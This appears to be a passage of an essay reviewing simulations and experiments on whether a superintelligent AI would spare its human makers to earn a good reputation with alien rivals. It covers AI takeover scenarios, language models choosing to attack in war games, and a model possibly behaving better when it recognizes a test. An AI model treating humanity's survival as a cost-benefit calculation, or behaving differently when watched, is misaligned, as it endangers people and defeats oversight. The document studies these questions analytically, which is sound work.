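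So deeper reasoning alone ended the attacks, despite the paper's title. The attacks returned when each civilization thought there was a 50% chance that the other had no reluctance at all. A strong civilization that was nearly sure the other would overtake it then attacked in 14% to 23% of cases. The margin of error is almost 25 percentage points, so the simulation is weak evidence of how often this would happen. The weak civilization also hid 31% to 50% of the time, compared with at most 8% when it had no such doubt.

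This modestly supports the reputation argument, because doubt about intentions caused the attacks and a good record might reduce that doubt. But a strong civilization with no reluctance to attack always did so, whatever it believed about the other, so a good record would not have stopped it.

The attack payoff also doesn't separate moral reluctance from the resources an attack uses up. Kuusela and Roy assume that weapons use up a negligible amount of resources. If attacking another galaxy used up a lot, a rival with no morals could behave like one of their reluctant civilizations. Their simulation also leaves out light-speed delays and unseen witnesses, because attacks arrive instantly and both sides know where the other is.

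### Strikes that others can see

*Dark Forest Theory* simulates both conflict and reputation. In one version, a hundred civilizations inherit two traits, whether to broadcast and whether to strike anyone they find. One in ten is hostile and strikes regardless of its traits. Strikes travel at the speed of light and succeed 70% of the time. Each strike may also reveal the striker to everyone else. When a civilization dies, the offspring of a survivor takes its place, and survivors with more peaceful contacts have more offspring.

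Ou ran this simulation twelve times for 3,000 steps each. In every run, the share of civilizations with the trait for striking others fell to 2% or less, although striking is the safer choice at these settings according to Ou's theorem. The theorem covers two civilizations that have found each other, but in the simulation a civilization usually finds one that hasn't yet found it. Striking then removes a neighbor that was no immediate danger and may expose the striker. The trait survived only when 30% of civilizations were hostile, strikes worked 95% of the time and no other civilization could see the strikes. Even then, strikers were a majority of the non-hostile civilizations in only four of twelve runs.

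In the other version, civilizations grow, occasionally become five times as capable in a single step, and choose by applying Ou's formulas. Here non-hostile civilizations struck often, but they chose their targets by size:

| Size of the civilization found | Share that non-hostile civilizations struck |
|---|---|
| At least five times smaller | 68% |
| Two to five times smaller | 60% |
| About equal | 1% |
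| Larger | 0% |

Removing the hostile civilizations from the simulation made almost no difference. Strong civilizations struck weak ones because a strike was safe and used up only 0.05% of what extinction would destroy. When Ou raised that figure to 5%, the typical share of discoveries that ended in a strike fell from 36% to 1%. Making strikes more visible instead lowered the share to 14%.

Only about 13% of newcomers in this simulated universe survived their first 100 steps, so a young AI there would have good reason to grow quickly. This supports the idea that an AI should hurry through its most vulnerable period, but it is less relevant to a meeting after hundreds of millions of years. By then, according to the grabby aliens model, each side would hold at least 100,000 galaxies. One side might well be five times larger than the other, but destroying 100,000 galaxies would still take a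 lot of resources.

Neither version tests reputation. A visible strike makes the striker easier to find, but it doesn't lower other civilizations' opinion of the striker. In the version with reasoning, civilizations learn how often others are destroyed but not which neighbor destroyed them. Other civilizations would therefore treat an AI that had killed its makers the same as one that had spared them.

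Kwan Hong Tan's agent-based model, *When does a Dark Forest emerge?* (2026), gives witnesses a larger role. As Dam describes it, civilizations enter and leave a bounded galaxy, and an attack makes nearby observers more hostile. Tan concludes that a dark forest emerges under some conditions and not others. But the observers' reaction is built into the model's rules, so the model can't show whether real witnesses would become more hostile. The attackers also consider only retaliation by their target, so the model doesn't test whether fear of witnesses would hold them back.

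*Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), which bears on the race argument, simulates two civilizations spreading through one galaxy. When they started at about the same time, each ended up with roughly half. When one started somewhat earlier, it either wiped out the other or left it a few planets. A head start can determine which civilization gets nearly all of a galaxy, but a delay of a month or a year would rarely change which one was ahead.

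### Language models as players

*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (2024) introduced CosmoAgent, an early attempt to simulate contact with aliens using language models. The models play civilizations with different moral outlooks and out-of-date information about each other. CosmoAgent is now mainly of historical interest because the models of early 2024 were much weaker than today's.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game. In each round, two copies of a model choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The prompt ranks attacking a peaceful opponent as the best outcome, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The players are therefore like the greedy rivals of the previous section. Either player could stand for the AI or for a rival.

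The game lasted at most ten rounds, but in the baseline the players did not know the number. Chupilkin compared the baseline with three variations: adding a third player, telling the players that there were exactly ten rounds, and letting them send public messages. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games per condition.

| Condition | Games that ended in war, out of 80 | Wars that began in round 1 | Wars with more than one attacker |
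|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52 | 51 | 27 |
| Three players | 65 | 59 | 51 |
| Known final round | 80 | 60 | 52 |
| Public messages | 34 | 33 | 7 |

The choice of model affected how often games led to war about as much as the rules did. Across all conditions, GPT-5 went to war in 96% of its games and Sonnet in 33%.

Some of the increase with three players comes from having one more player who might attack. But Sonnet never fought in the baseline and fought in 30% of its three-player games, so the extra player also changed how Sonnet chose. This doesn't refute Jebari and Asker's argument that unseen civilizations make peace more likely. Their argument depends on third parties that might be preventing attacks, but in Chupilkin's game a third player can't respond to an attack because the first one ends the game.

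Wars fell from 52 to 34 when players could exchange messages, but almost all of that drop came before anyone had read a message. Players could read each other's messages only from the second round on, and nearly all the wars began in the first. The drop is therefore weak evidence that civilizations could reassure each other by talking. Perhaps players who expected to talk later saw more reason to keep the game going, or the mention of messages made cooperation seem like the expected behavior.

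Similarly, *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more in the final round of repeated games when there were messages of any kind. Random sequences tended to raise cooperation more than meaningful messages did. These results make it hard to conclude from the effect of messages that a player's words, let alone its record, persuaded anyone.

Language models also learn from human writing, which includes a lot of game theory. In Chupilkin's games with a known final round, Gemini's output named backward induction, or reasoning back from the last move, and worked through it step by step. The models may have been repeating the theory that the experiment was meant to test. This is a bigger problem for predicting the behavior of aliens than for predicting that of an AI from Earth, which might well descend from such models.

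### Would the AI be in a last round?

When the models in Chupilkin's games knew which round was the last, war broke out in every game, including Sonnet's, which had no wars in the baseline. The reasoning is the same as in the chain store example, and all but one of the 80 wars began before round ten.

Other experiments give less uniform results. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models and 7,668 ten-round sequences of cooperation games. Some models cooperated even in the last round and mentioned fairness in their reasoning. In comparable experiments with people, 10% to 20% typically still cooperate in the last round. Other models built trust and then exploited it at the end, and some refused to cooperate throughout. The paper's games continue after a betrayal, so players can respond to it, which they can't do in Chupilkin's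 experiment.

Cooperation can be very stable when players don't know when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The models could talk but didn't know how many rounds there were, and they cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through the last round.

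Even if an AI meets each rival only once, the two may then share a border and deal with each other for billions of years. The universe's usable energy will run out eventually, but neither AI could know which exchange would be the last. Their situation is therefore closer to the games with an unknown end than to a last round, where an AI might have no reason to behave well.

The comparison fails if one AI can destroy the other with a single strike, because the game can then end in the first round. Chupilkin's baseline game allows such a strike, and 65% of those games ended in war even though the players didn't know how long a game might last.

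A long future together gives the AI a reason to treat its neighbor well, but doesn't give it a reason to have spared humans before the first round. In Chupilkin's games, the players start with no record of how the other has treated anyone else. Testing the reputation argument would require such a record and players who care about it.

### How people judge the treatment of a third party

Aliens who learned that an AI had spared its makers would have to infer from that how it would treat them. People make inferences like this, and Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Paul Bloom and David Rand measured one in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (*Nature*, 2016).

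The experiment had two stages. In the first, a bystander learned that one player had refused to share money with another. The bystander could then pay to punish the selfish player. In the second, an investor who knew what the bystander had done decided how much money to entrust to the bystander. The money grew in value before it reached the bystander, who then decided how much to return. The investor is in the aliens' position, the bystander is in the AI's, and the player who got nothing is the closest match for humanity.

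Investors put more trust in bystanders who had punished than in those who had not, and the punishers did return more. In another version, where bystanders could also help the victim directly, they punished less often. Punishing was then weaker evidence of trustworthiness, while helping was strong evidence.

This is the best experimental support for the premise that aliens would treat an AI better for having spared humans. It shows that at least one intelligent species trusts strangers because of how they treated someone else. The advantage of helping over punishing is also encouraging, since keeping people alive is more like helping a victim than punishing an offender.

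But the investors' inference worked because people who help strangers also tend to honor trust. Nobody knows whether the same is true of AIs. Aliens that had met many AIs might learn how the two behaviors are related, but aliens meeting their first AI would have to guess.

The bystanders also gave up money that mattered within the game. An AI that spares humans may lose less than a billionth of its resources, and the experiment doesn't show that such a small sacrifice would impress anyone.

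A related experiment suggests that the AI's motive for sparing humans would make it seem less trustworthy. In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016), Jordan, Hoffman, Martin Nowak and Rand found that people place more trust in someone who agrees to help without first checking how much it will cost, and that those who help this way are more trustworthy. The AI in the reputation argument spares humans only after calculating that the expected reward exceeds the loss. Aliens who judged character as people do would trust it less if they knew this, and they might well assume that any superintelligence had made such a calculation.

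### What a closer experiment would need

A closer test could assign language models to three roles. The first player controls something that a powerless second player needs, and can take it to get a head start in a contest with a third. In half of the games, the third player sees how the first treated the second before deciding whether to fight or cooperate. Researchers could vary how large a head start the first player gets by taking everything, and whether it can fake its record.

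This design would test both arguments together. If the first player spared the powerless one more often when the third could see, the prospect of judgment would be affecting its choice. If it spared the powerless player less often as the head start grew, the race would be affecting its choice too. The third player's choices would show whether sparing someone earned any reward, which usually has to be assumed in the reputation argument.

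The results would still come from contests between models that learned from human writing. A model might also recognize the experiment as a test of its character and behave better than otherwise. Making the players more alien, for example by training them from scratch in a simulated world, would reduce these problems, but the researchers' choice of rules for that world might then determine the outcome.

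Humanity's position would be the hardest part to reproduce in an experiment. The victim in Jordan's experiment can't fight back either, but loses only a little money and is protected by the researchers. A player's decent treatment of the victim is therefore very weak evidence of how it would treat people whom nobody could protect.
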